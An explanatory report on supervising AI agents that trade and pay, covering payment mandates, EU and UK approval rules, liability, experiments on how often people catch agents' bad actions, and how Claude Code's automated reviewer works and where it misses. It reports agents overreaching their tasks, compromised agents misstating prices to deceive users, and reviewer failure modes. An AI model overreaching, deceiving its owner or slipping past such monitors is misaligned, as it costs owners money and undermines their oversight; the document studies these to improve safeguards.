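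At the other extreme, a single approval can cover every trade a strategy makes. Finder suggests that cautious investors consider one such service, SoFi's Composer, which runs predefined strategies that the customer has reviewed. Because these strategies follow fixed rules, the customer can at least know in advance what would trigger a purchase or sale.

### Payment mandates

Unlike a broker, a shop that receives an order from an unfamiliar agent has no existing relationship with the agent's owner, so it can't easily tell whether the owner wanted the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, first published in September 2025, tries to solve this with *mandates*, which are digitally signed records of what the owner authorised. The signature lets others check who signed the record and whether anyone has altered it.

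In that first version, a purchase with the customer present worked as follows:

1. The customer asks for running shoes in size 43. The agent finds a pair and asks the shop for an offer.
2. The shop lists the exact item, price, delivery details and refund terms, and signs the list. It has now committed itself to that offer.
3. The customer checks the list on their own device and approves it, for example with a fingerprint. The device adds the customer's signature, which completes the *cart mandate*.
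4. A separate *payment mandate* tells the card network and the customer's bank that an agent took part and that the customer was present. The bank can use this information when it decides whether to allow the payment.

If the customer won't be present for the purchase, they sign an *intent mandate* in advance. In it, they might instruct the agent to buy a particular pair of shoes if the price falls to €110 before the end of the month. The mandate also includes the agent's own restatement of the request, so that the customer can spot a misunderstanding before signing. When the price falls, the agent presents the mandate to the shop, which checks whether its offer matches. If the shop is unsure, it can ask for the customer to come back and confirm. The bank can then see from the payment mandate that the customer was absent.

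A cart mandate is a user's approval of one purchase at runtime, while an intent mandate authorises purchases in advance, within set limits and until an expiry date. The expiry date is an improvement on the permissions of many coding agents, which last until someone remembers to withdraw them.

A request for "comfortable" shoes is as hard for software to check as a vague trading instruction. The shop has a conflict of interest in judging such a request, because it earns money if it decides that its product meets it. An agent could also use a single mandate to make several purchases if it showed the mandate to ten shops. To prevent this, someone, such as the customer's bank, must track whether the agent has already used the mandate.

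A valid signature doesn't show that the customer read what they signed, so mandates don't prevent approval fatigue. They do provide better evidence than an ordinary log, since neither the shop nor the customer can change them undetected. That can work against the customer, because someone who signed for size 43 but wanted 42 will find it harder to argue that the agent made the mistake.

### What Visa and Mastercard add

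Visa and Mastercard offer services that support agents' card payments, as Fortune (2026) reported. Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, replace the card number with a token, a substitute number tied to a particular agent. A thief who copied the token would have trouble using it elsewhere. Robinhood's virtual card number lacks this protection when an agent types it into an ordinary checkout page.

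Mastercard's and Visa's designs have much in common. Mastercard registers and verifies agents before they can pay, and builds on the tokens it already used for phone payments. Visa lets customers set spending limits and conditions, and collects information about each purchase to help enforce them and settle disputes. In October 2025 Visa added its Trusted Agent Protocol, in which an agent signs its messages to a shop's website so that the shop can tell it from an anonymous bot before checkout.

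When a bank decides whether to allow a card payment, it normally knows the shop and the amount but not the individual items, so even if it knows which agent is paying, it usually can't check that the agent is buying the right thing. It could enforce a limit of €120 at a shoe shop, but to enforce the shoe size it would need something like a mandate, which can cover what the agent buys as well as how much it spends.

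### Approval thresholds in European payment law

European law specifies when a person must approve an electronic payment. *Strong customer authentication* requires two different kinds of proof, such as a phone and a fingerprint. For online payments, Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389 also ties the authentication to a specific amount and payee. If either changes, the authentication is no longer valid. Under this strict form of runtime approval, an agent that obtained approval for €110 couldn't use it to spend €130.

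The regulation exempts some payments from authentication, within limits on amount, count and fraud rate. An online payment of up to €30 can go through without authentication. This exemption ends once the customer's exempt payments since the last authentication exceed €100 in total or five in number, depending on which measure the bank uses. For an agent making many small purchases, this would work like RTS 6's compulsory check after a set number of trades.

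Larger payments can qualify if the payment provider judges them to be low-risk and keeps its overall fraud rate low enough:

| Largest exempt payment | Highest fraud rate for online card payments | Highest fraud rate for online bank transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The rate is the value of fraudulent payments as a share of all payments of that type. A card provider that loses more than €1.30 to fraud per €1,000 can't use this exemption. One that wants to exempt payments of up to €500 must keep its losses below 10 cents per €1,000. A provider loses the right to skip approval if its fraud rate rises above the limit.

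Wang and colleagues argue that agents should ask for approval according to the risk of each action, but they find no production system that fully does this. Payment companies have used a crude version for years. Their version isn't ready for agents because it relies on the fraud rate, which doesn't count honest mistakes. If an agent wasted 1% of its spending on things nobody wanted, the waste would be nearly eight times the highest permitted fraud rate, but the official fraud rate wouldn't change.

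When the customer is absent, the rules also suit subscriptions and payments to familiar payees better than purchases by an agent that compares prices at dozens of unfamiliar shops. A customer can authenticate once when agreeing to a subscription, after which the shop collects each payment. The regulation has exemptions for payees on the customer's trusted list and for repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee.

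The figures may change because EU legislators provisionally agreed in November 2025 on a new Payment Services Regulation, which keeps strong authentication but calls for new technical standards.

### Recurring payments in the UK

The UK's *variable recurring payments* are a closer match for an agent's envelope. The customer authenticates once with their bank and agrees to a maximum for each payment, a maximum for a period such as a month and, optionally, an end date. A provider can then start payments within those limits without asking again, and the bank refuses any that exceed them.

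For example, a customer might allow £50 per payment and £200 per month until the end of the year. After four £50 payments in a month, the bank refuses a fifth. The bank keeps the running total, so the limit holds even if a faulty agent loses count of what it has spent.

In 2021 the UK's competition authority required the largest banks to offer these payments for "sweeping", which moves money between a customer's own accounts. The banking industry has since worked on extending them to businesses. Sweeping is a low-risk test for an automated payer because a mistake normally leaves the money with the same person. An agent that pays strangers would need much tighter limits.

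### Who bears the loss

Turning approvals on or off at Robinhood changes the chance of a loss from an agent's bad trade, but PYMNTS points out in *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) that the customer bears the loss either way. Daodu concludes in *Coinbase Now Lets AI Agents Trade in Your Crypto Account* (2026) that Coinbase's safeguards also leave most of the risk with the user.

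Payments are more complicated because the law distinguishes between authorised and unauthorised ones.

| Mode | Bad trade at Robinhood | Unwanted payment |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime approval | Customer | Usually the customer, who approved it |
| Envelope | Customer | Usually the customer if it was within the limits. Beyond them, the customer has a better case for a refund |
| Logged only | Customer | Depends on how broad a permission the customer gave |

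Under current EU law, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. If the bank didn't require strong authentication, the customer bears none of the loss unless they acted fraudulently. These rules protect customers whose card details are stolen, but they offer much less protection when a customer's own agent buys the wrong shoes, because the customer gave it permission to buy.

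US rules on debit cards and bank transfers raise the same difficulty. Under Regulation E, if a customer gives a person the means to make transfers, that person's transfers count as authorised until the customer tells the bank that the person may no longer make them. It isn't clear how a rule about a "person" applies to software. Fortune lists responsibility for failed and fraudulent payments among the unsolved problems of shopping by agent. An envelope could help a customer in such a dispute, since a written limit of $100 is good evidence that they didn't authorise $900.

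Customers can sometimes recover a payment even if it was authorised. A *chargeback* lets a customer's bank take back a card payment, for example when goods never arrive or a shop charges twice. Customers often have about 120 days to dispute a charge. An agent's poor choice isn't normally a valid reason for a chargeback, but shoppers in the EU can return most goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason. If the agent buys €110 shoes in the wrong size and the return costs €6, the customer gets back about 95% of the money.

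For payments that a shop initiates, EU law also lets the customer ask for a refund within eight weeks if they didn't agree to an exact amount and the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected. This helps when a subscription suddenly doubles in price, but it is less useful when an agent makes a series of ordinary purchases that the customer didn't need.

These remedies make logging alone a reasonable choice for returnable goods, if the customer reads the log in time to return them. A monthly review would miss many 14-day return periods, so a weekly one would be better. The equivalent period for US share trades at absurd prices is about 30 minutes.

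Once the network has confirmed a crypto transfer, no bank or card company can reverse it, and the sender can only ask the recipient to return the money. This was the problem when an agent made a mistaken crypto transfer in 2026. Buying the wrong coin on an exchange is less serious, because the owner can sell it at the market price. An owner could therefore let an agent trade within limits but require approval for every transfer out of the account, or allow transfers only to a short list of addresses.

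### Does optional approval leave the customer in control?

Robinhood tells its card customers that, because they can approve each purchase, "you maintain complete control". This is a fair description for customers who keep approvals on and read the requests. The same page says that turning approvals off is the customer's decision, but customers who do so give up their veto over individual purchases. If they have only a monthly limit, they control how much the agent can spend but have little say in what it buys.

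The claim that customers stay in control is weaker for trading. Robinhood tells customers "you stay in control" on *Put institutional power to work*, the product page for its agents, but warns in the page's risk warnings that AI-driven strategies can move quickly and "be difficult to monitor or stop in real time". Customers can stop future trades, but Robinhood acknowledges that they may lose money first.

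Robinhood also says that it doesn't control, supervise, monitor or audit the agents, and leaves customers to make sure the agents work as intended. Few customers can examine a language model well enough to do that. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires someone involved to both understand the system and accept responsibility for it. Robinhood gives customers the responsibility, but it is doubtful that they understand the system well enough to meet this condition.

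The brokers can reasonably reply that people hand money to fund managers without approving each trade, and that a customer who puts $500 in a separate account has clearly decided how much to risk. The separate account is probably the best feature of Robinhood's design, because it works even when the customer is asleep and the agent ignores its instructions. But it supports a narrower claim, that the customer controls the size of the possible loss.

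An owner can partly test whether the broker enforces an approval rule by telling the agent never to trade without approval, then asking it in a later message to buy one cheap share immediately. If the order goes through without the broker requesting approval, the rule was only an instruction to the agent.

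## Experiments with people who approve agents' actions

An approval rule doesn't protect an owner who approves bad orders along with good ones, even if the broker enforces the rule perfectly. Two experiments published in August 2026 measured how often people stop an agent's bad actions. In one, people who reviewed every action stopped 60% of those that went beyond the agent's task. In the other, people stopped fewer than 14% of dangerous commands.

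### Approvals, automated review and rules compared

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people in the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry, to supervise a simulated AI assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. A session took about 11 minutes. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were *overreach*, meaning they went beyond those tasks. The assistant tried to buy $12 travel insurance, buy a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old timesheet, read bank transactions, read private messages, post publicly that its user was travelling, and phone the airport to confirm the flight.

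Thirty-four people approved or refused every action. For another 44, an automated reviewer (a language model) let eight actions through and escalated ten to them. Before the day began, the remaining 35 set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Five harmless actions outside these categories ran automatically.

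| | Approve every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

After adjustment, people with rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who reviewed every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). The gap between rules and automated review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. People who reviewed every action also refused about 6% of the necessary ones.

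The model escalated all seven cases of overreach, so people made the final decision on every one. The 53.9% is therefore a second measurement of human approval, with fewer routine requests, and gives little evidence of how well software can judge an action. People in this group spent about 12 seconds on each request, compared with 8 seconds for those who saw all 18, but they blocked no more overreach.

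### Why the rules gave the weakest protection

Most people who wrote rules did not set any limits. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. An "ask" rule requires approval at runtime, so they still had to make most of the decisions later in the day.

The 35 people faced 245 cases of overreach in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 led to approval requests, and people approved 133. So 133 of the 148 overreach actions that the assistant carried out had a person's explicit approval.

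People with rules approved 67% of the overreach requests they saw, while people who reviewed everything approved 40%. The lounge pass, for example, got through 61% of the time with rules and 32% without. Some of this gap arises because the strictest people had chosen "never" and so saw none of these requests. But that can't explain why the group with rules blocked less overreach in total, since the total includes refusals made by rules as well as by people. Yan's experiment can't identify the cause, but people who had chosen "ask" may have felt that they had already taken precautions.

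Participants also approved kinds of actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day, everyone answered questions about similar actions, such as whether the assistant should read their private messages without being asked. In 56 cases, a participant with an "ask" rule had answered "never" to the matching question. Participants approved the request in 24 of those cases.

The categories were too broad to separate good actions from bad ones. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the insurance and the lounge pass, but also the ride to the airport. A dollar threshold would have been worse. If purchases above $30 had needed approval, both unwanted purchases would have gone through unseen, and the owner would have had to approve the ride they had requested. A rule that named the payee, such as "up to $40 to the taxi company", would have worked. Yan suggests that software could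 propose narrow rules like this after a person has approved several similar requests.

The result is therefore evidence against broad rules with an "ask" option, but it is much weaker evidence about fixed limits. The "never" rules blocked all the overreach they covered, but they also blocked 11 necessary actions. For private data, "never" would have blocked no necessary actions, because both of the assistant's attempts to read it were overreach. Only 10 of the 35 people chose "never" for private data, though they could not have known what the assistant would do.

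Rules reduced the number of requests, but the saving in total time was too small to distinguish from chance. Writing the rules took about half a minute, and someone who kept the same rules for a month would spend that time only once.

People in all three groups reported feeling in control, including those who let the most overreach through. A broker therefore can't use customers' reports of feeling in control to show that they control their agents.

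### How far to trust Yan's figures

Everyone saw the same scripted day, and no real money or data was at risk. Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited 19 more for the rules group alone. Among the 94 people from the random stage, the gap between the rules group and the full-approval group was slightly larger, at 25 points, so the later recruits don't explain the result.

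The automated reviewer's decisions were also fixed in advance and identical for everyone. The experiment can't show what happens when such a reviewer wrongly lets an action through. It didn't depend on the software that Yan built and tested separately to sort agents' tools into categories.

Yan also decided what counted as overreach, and participants may have disagreed. Of the people who reviewed every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport, and many may have been glad of the call. Excluding that action, they blocked 68% of overreach instead of 60%. Turan had the same problem with the coding actions in the fatigue simulation, where reviewers agreed only moderately about which ones were risky.

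### The test with 1,053 paid testers

The much lower catch rate comes from Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and it works partly through shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer's operating system. In manual mode, it asks the user to approve these commands. In auto mode, an automated reviewer checks each action instead.

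A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, because only the text had changed. The automated reviewer then judged the same commands.

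| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 143 commands (13.6%) and the automated reviewer stopped 937 (89%). Requiring both to approve every command would have stopped 943 (89.6%), only six more than the automated reviewer alone. People might do better if the reviewer sent them only a few doubtful cases, but the study didn't test this.

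The testers also did worse later in a session, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is the most direct measurement so far of approval fatigue in people supervising an agent. Even the early rate was far below that of the perfect reviewer in Turan's simulation. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to insert the command.

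Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, which it published while making auto mode the default for many customers. The most important omission from its announcement is how often the reviewer blocked harmless commands. Without that rate, the 89% means little, because a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100% and been useless. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands either. Anthropic also tested the reviewer against attackers who tried to get past it, but those tests involved no human approvers.

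The testers had little reason to be careful, because the files weren't theirs and mistakes had no consequences for them. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual.

### Why one group stopped 60% and the other 14%

Fatigue explains very little of the difference. Anthropic's testers stopped only 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

The wording of the requests probably matters more. Yan's participants read descriptions such as "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass", while the testers had to work out what a command would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, links 31 of those reports to approval requests that showed a command but not its effect. One such command, "python3 setup.py", looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file.

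Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how the information on an approval screen affects people's decisions. They gave each of 80 volunteers one of four approval screens and 12 requests from an agent to judge, half of them harmful. The tasks covered email, documents and company purchasing. In one example, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong. A trading agent could do something similar by moving cash set aside for a tax bill into the trading account, then asking to buy a permitted share.

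| What the screen showed | Harmful requests stopped | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

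Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it around the combined effect may have helped further, but with only 20 people per screen, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. For the few harmful requests where the harm depended on how several earlier steps connected, people approved 7 of 30 with each of those two screens.

The better screens took about twice as long to read as the short description. For the rebalancing agent, an equivalent screen would show the owner's instruction next to the resulting holdings. Even then, approval might not be the best control. In the earlier cost comparison, a reviewer had to stop more than 76% of wrong orders to beat a $1,000 cap, and reviewers using the best screen stopped slightly fewer than that.

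Better wording can't explain the whole difference. Even with the short description, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers stopped 45% of harmful requests, compared with 17% for Anthropic's testers early on. The volunteers saw six harmful requests out of 12 and Yan's participants saw seven out of 18, but each tester saw only one in a whole session. Someone who has just refused a request has more reason to read the next one carefully than someone who has seen only harmless requests.

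Each request also interrupted the testers during a coding task, whereas Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions, "like supervising a new assistant". The possible harm was also more personal in Yan's study, at least in imagination, because the assistant asked to read participants' own messages and spend their money.

Nobody has varied these factors one at a time with the same people and tasks, so their separate effects are unknown. A private owner who approves trades can get requests in plain language and has real money at stake, which should help. But a good agent makes few mistakes, so the owner will see wrong orders about as rarely as the testers saw dangerous commands. Yan's 60% is probably too optimistic for that owner, and 13.6% may be too pessimistic.

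### How quickly attention fades

Psychologists studied these problems long before AI agents existed. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it independently. Bainbridge pointed out in "Ironies of Automation" that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the practice they need to step in. Later research on computer security found that people accept familiar-looking consent boxes out of habit, and that the design of a warning strongly affects whether they obey it. These findings make careless approval of agents' actions unsurprising, but they don't show how often people will miss a bad order.

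*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people each used a coding agent for six programming tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks. In another two, the defect made the checks fail visibly. The participants were accepting finished work rather than approving single actions, but when the checks passed, they had the same reason to relax as an owner whose agent's order has passed every limit check.

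Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. In 79% of the tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Asking owners about their confidence would therefore be a poor way to decide which approvals need a second look. Time spent on the task was a better guide, since participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't.

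A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible one, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and the 11 tasks came from six people. Across all the tasks, seeing a visible failure first made no difference.

The effect of feedback may last longer. Halfway through the session, Dissanayake and colleagues showed people the results of their first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could explain some of the rise. A trading system could do the same by occasionally inserting a fake bad order into the approval queue, then telling the owner whether they had caught it. This would also measure the owner's catch rate, which is needed for the cost comparison and can't be learned from ordinary approvals.

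Attention can also decline over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined records of people reviewing code written by AI agents and found that the reviewers approved more of it over time while writing 28% fewer comments on specific lines. The people whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments, which looks more like a loss of scrutiny than like reviewers correctly learning that the agents were reliable.

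### When the agent's own information is false

An attentive reviewer can still approve a bad action if the agent supplies false information. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people carry out realistic tasks with agents that an attacker had secretly compromised. In a travel task, the agent overstated one company's price to steer the user towards a competitor.

With only a general disclaimer at the start, people reported something odd in 8.6% of cases. The rate rose to 20% with a reminder beside every answer, and to 25% with an alert that interrupted people when the output was suspicious. People with technical expertise did no better than others. Li and colleagues partly attribute this to people concentrating on finishing the task, which fits the poor results of Anthropic's testers.

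So three-quarters of the deceptions went unnoticed even with an alert. An approval screen for trades should take its prices and holdings directly from the broker, because an owner can't spot an inflated price if the agent is the only source. Hossain and colleagues' screens likewise showed what independent software had recorded instead of the agent's own account.

### Approving steps, plans or results

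Approving every step may not help even when people take it seriously. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested 248 people with an assistant that wrote a plan and then carried it out. The six tasks included paying a $12,000 credit card bill and exchanging currency. Some people could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each step, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

The assistant completed 54% of tasks correctly with no human involvement and 53% when people approved each step. Approval raised the success rate from 6% to 23% for a travel booking, where the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. For the card payment, the rate was 78% without approval and 72% with it, a difference that could be chance. The assistant used GPT-3.5, a very old model, so the success rates themselves are out of date.

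The currency task exposed a more basic weakness of runtime approval, which is that people can only refuse transactions the agent proposes. The user wanted two transactions, but the assistant put both into a single step of its plan and then carried out only one. All 127 people who couldn't edit the plan got the wrong result, including the 64 who approved each step. An owner who approves single orders could likewise miss that the agent sold A but never bought B.

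A few people fixed this when they could edit the plan, with success rates of 10% to 13%. But people also damaged plans that were already correct. On a simple alarm-setting task, the success rate fell from 95% to 75% for people who could edit the plan but not check the steps. A safer design for trading might let the owner reject a whole plan but not rewrite it.

Most agents ask for confirmation only at the end of a task, if they ask at all. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tested checks placed partway through, using a model that compared the time each check takes with the work that would be wasted if an error were found late. Of the 48 people who tried both versions, 39 preferred the checks partway through. People finished tasks 13.5% faster on average with these checks, because they caught errors before the agent had built on them. In trading, the last useful check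 comes before the first order goes out, because an owner can't undo a filled order and run the task again.

Asking for approval at the final step can also be too late to affect the important choices. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents that shopped and browsed on manipulative websites. Supervision helped people avoid the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks, but they tended to watch only the agent's chosen path and overlook the rest of the page. One agent asked for confirmation before placing an order but had already chosen between several suitable options without asking, which frustrated its users. An owner who sees only "buy 30 B" is in the same position, because the agent has already rejected every alternative.

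### Experiments with purchases and investments

The preference for "ask" in Yan's study also appears in research on shopping agents. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, asked 15 people to imagine themselves as particular shoppers and choose whether an agent should "don't buy", "confirm first" or "buy automatically" in 270 cases. Even when the product suited the shopper, the price was normal and returns were allowed, only 26 of 63 answers were "buy automatically", while 33 were "confirm first".

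The 15 people disagreed a lot with each other, but each was fairly consistent. After 30 to 40 of one person's answers, a simple statistical model could predict whether that person would allow an automatic purchase about 79% of the time. An owner who finds it hard to write trading rules could similarly judge 40 sample orders, and software could propose limits based on the answers. The sample orders would need to resemble the real ones, because Shimizu and colleagues found that a model trained on one person's answers about clothes predicted their answers about hotels badly. Two of the 15 people co-wrote the study, though leaving them out didn't change the main patterns.

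People's tendency to follow AI investment advice is well documented. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 400 South Korean employees divided an imaginary pension between eleven products. Each then saw an AI recommendation, randomly assigned to be aggressive or conservative. 81% then changed their portfolio, and almost all of them moved towards the recommendation they had received. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference.

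However, people who changed their portfolio made only about half of the suggested adjustment. An approval screen that offers only "approve" and "refuse" doesn't allow that compromise. If the screen also let the owner reduce the quantity, a doubtful owner might buy 15 shares instead of 30. This would limit the damage if the order was too large, but if the trade was in the wrong direction, it would only halve the mistake.

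People can be good at judging investments when that is their whole task. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026), people acting as advisers endorsed high-risk fraudulent investments only 13% to 14% of the time before anyone put pressure on them, and seven AI models never did. These people did far better than Anthropic's testers, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. The result suggests that an owner might catch more problems by assessing a few proposed investments properly than by approving a stream of orders between other jobs.

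The closest experiment to professional oversight took place at a large German savings bank. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) compared investment advice from AI alone with advice on which a human banker had the final say. According to a summary from HEC Paris, the business school where two of the researchers work, the bankers did not necessarily make the advice worse, and customers followed it more closely because a person's involvement made them comfortable. This is useful if the banker catches errors, but customers will also follow bad advice more closely if the banker approves everything.

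### Professional traders under time pressure

No published experiment has tested professional traders approving an AI agent's orders under time pressure. The bankers in Yang and colleagues' study were professionals, but they reviewed advice for customers rather than trading orders while prices were changing. The other experiments mostly used members of the public, volunteers or software testers, and hardly any of these participants risked their own money.

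It is hard to guess how traders would compare with the participants in these experiments. Traders understand orders better than most people understand shell commands, and they could lose a bonus or a job over a bad trade. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, advanced programmers resolved 57% of hidden defects and beginners 17%. But expertise did not protect users in Li and colleagues' study, where the agent was deceiving them.

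Time pressure would probably make approval less reliable. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support for emergency doctors, reviews earlier experiments in which people in a hurry tended to stick with whichever came first, the AI's recommendation or their own decision. An order sent for approval is a recommendation that arrives before the trader has made a decision, so a trader with ten seconds to respond may be more likely to accept it than one with a minute.

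A realistic test would be expensive because wrong orders would have to be rare. Suppose one order in 200 is wrong and each trader reviews 200 orders a day in a simulated market. Fifty traders would see about 500 wrong orders in ten days, enough to measure their average catch rate to within about four or five percentage points. Comparing ten seconds of review time with a minute, or a bare order with a screen showing the resulting holdings, would need a similar number of traders for each version.

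## Tests of software that checks actions in place of a person

People miss many bad actions even when their only job is to review them, so an owner may prefer to leave the checking to software. There are three main ways to do this. A fixed rule, such as a cap on order size, runs outside the model and always gives the same answer. An automated reviewer, usually a second model, can judge each action. Or the agent can decide when to ask a person.

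### One order, three checks

Suppose the rebalancing agent should buy 30 shares of B for $600. The table shows three ways the order could go wrong and how each check would respond.

| What goes wrong | $700 order limit | Model that reviews the order | Agent that asks when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent enters 300 shares instead of 30 | Always refuses | Will probably notice | Asks only if it notices the slip |
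| The agent sells 30 shares instead of buying them | Lets it through | Can notice if it sees the holdings and the owner's instruction | Asks only if it doubts its own reasoning |
| The agent already bought the 30 shares, but its records don't show this | Lets it through | Can notice only if it sees the broker's records | Has no reason to ask |

Persuasion can't change the fixed limit, but the limit checks only the size of the order. The reviewing model can compare the order with what the owner wanted, but it can also approve a wrong order or block a right one. The agent has the most information about its own uncertainty, but a misunderstanding that leads it to place a wrong order can also make it confident that the order is right.

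### Agents that decide when to ask

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, who derived the escalation threshold, also tested when eight language models escalate in practice. The models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan, and after each prediction chose whether to act on it or escalate. The prompt usually included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for that kind of case, so the researchers could see how the models reacted as the stated accuracy rose.

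A model's implied threshold is the accuracy at which it escalates half the time. For GPT-5-mini this was about 53%, so it often acted on predictions little better than chance. Two models had thresholds above 100%, so they would probably escalate even when the prediction was certain to be right. A model's size and family were poor predictors of its threshold. Two Qwen models had thresholds of 56% and 81%, and two GPT-5 models had 53% and 91%.

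In the earlier example, where a review costs $2 and an error costs $40, the right threshold is 95%. An agent with a threshold of 53% would often place an order when it was only 60% likely to be right, at an expected cost of $16. An agent that always asks wastes much less on each order, but it fills the reviewer's queue.

The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. Their average estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its true accuracy of 78%, but its estimates for particular types of case ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. A trading agent with the same fault would ask a person about roughly the right number of orders but often choose the wrong ones.

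DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to improve two of the models. They told the models that a wrong action was four times as bad as escalating, which means a model should act only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. They also let the models reason for longer. The table shows how often each model made the better choice.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 62.0% | 64.7% |
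| Told the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Further training worked better still. The researchers trained the Qwen model on worked examples that showed how to take the accuracy from the prompt and calculate the expected cost of acting. It then made the right choice almost 100% of the time, including on a film-recommendation task that was not in its training. But the model still couldn't judge its own reliability. When the researchers removed the accuracy figure from the prompt, it made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and its score fell to about 84%.

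Nobody gives a trading agent a reliable figure for its chance of being right, so its owner would have to estimate one from similar past orders. The experiment also used yes-or-no predictions with fixed costs, whereas the costs of real orders vary and are hard to know. None of the eight models is among the strongest today, so the exact thresholds are out of date. Their wide spread is still a good reason to test a new model on sample orders before letting it decide when to ask.

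### How Claude Code's automated reviewer works

The best-documented automated reviewer is the one in Claude Code's auto mode, which stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the comparison with paid testers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how an action passes through it:

1. Actions that only read or search go ahead without review.
2. Edits to files inside the user's project also go ahead, because programmers can usually inspect and reverse them later.
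3. Everything else, including shell commands and requests to websites, goes to a reviewing model. The model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the quick check flags an action, the model reasons about it at more length and makes the final decision.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, it stops instead. A trading agent would need a more careful fallback, because stopping between a sale and the matching purchase would leave the account unbalanced.

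The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its earlier actions. This prevents the agent from arguing for a bad action and stops hostile text on a website from reaching the reviewer. But the reviewer often lacks facts it needs. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job 123, the reviewer can't check whose job that is.

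In Anthropic's first tests, the full process blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. The comparison with paid testers gave no rate for harmless commands, and this figure partly fills that gap, although it comes from an earlier version. The reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

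If ten of 10,000 actions were dangerous, the reviewer would, at those rates, stop about eight of them, let two through and block 40 harmless ones. The quick check alone missed 6.6% of the 52 cases but blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. If similar rates applied to trading, an owner whose agent places 20 orders a day might accept this stricter check, since it would raise fewer than two false alarms a day.

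In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asked the agent to clean up some proposed code changes had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Similarly, "tidy up my technology shares" doesn't authorise an agent to sell them all. Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

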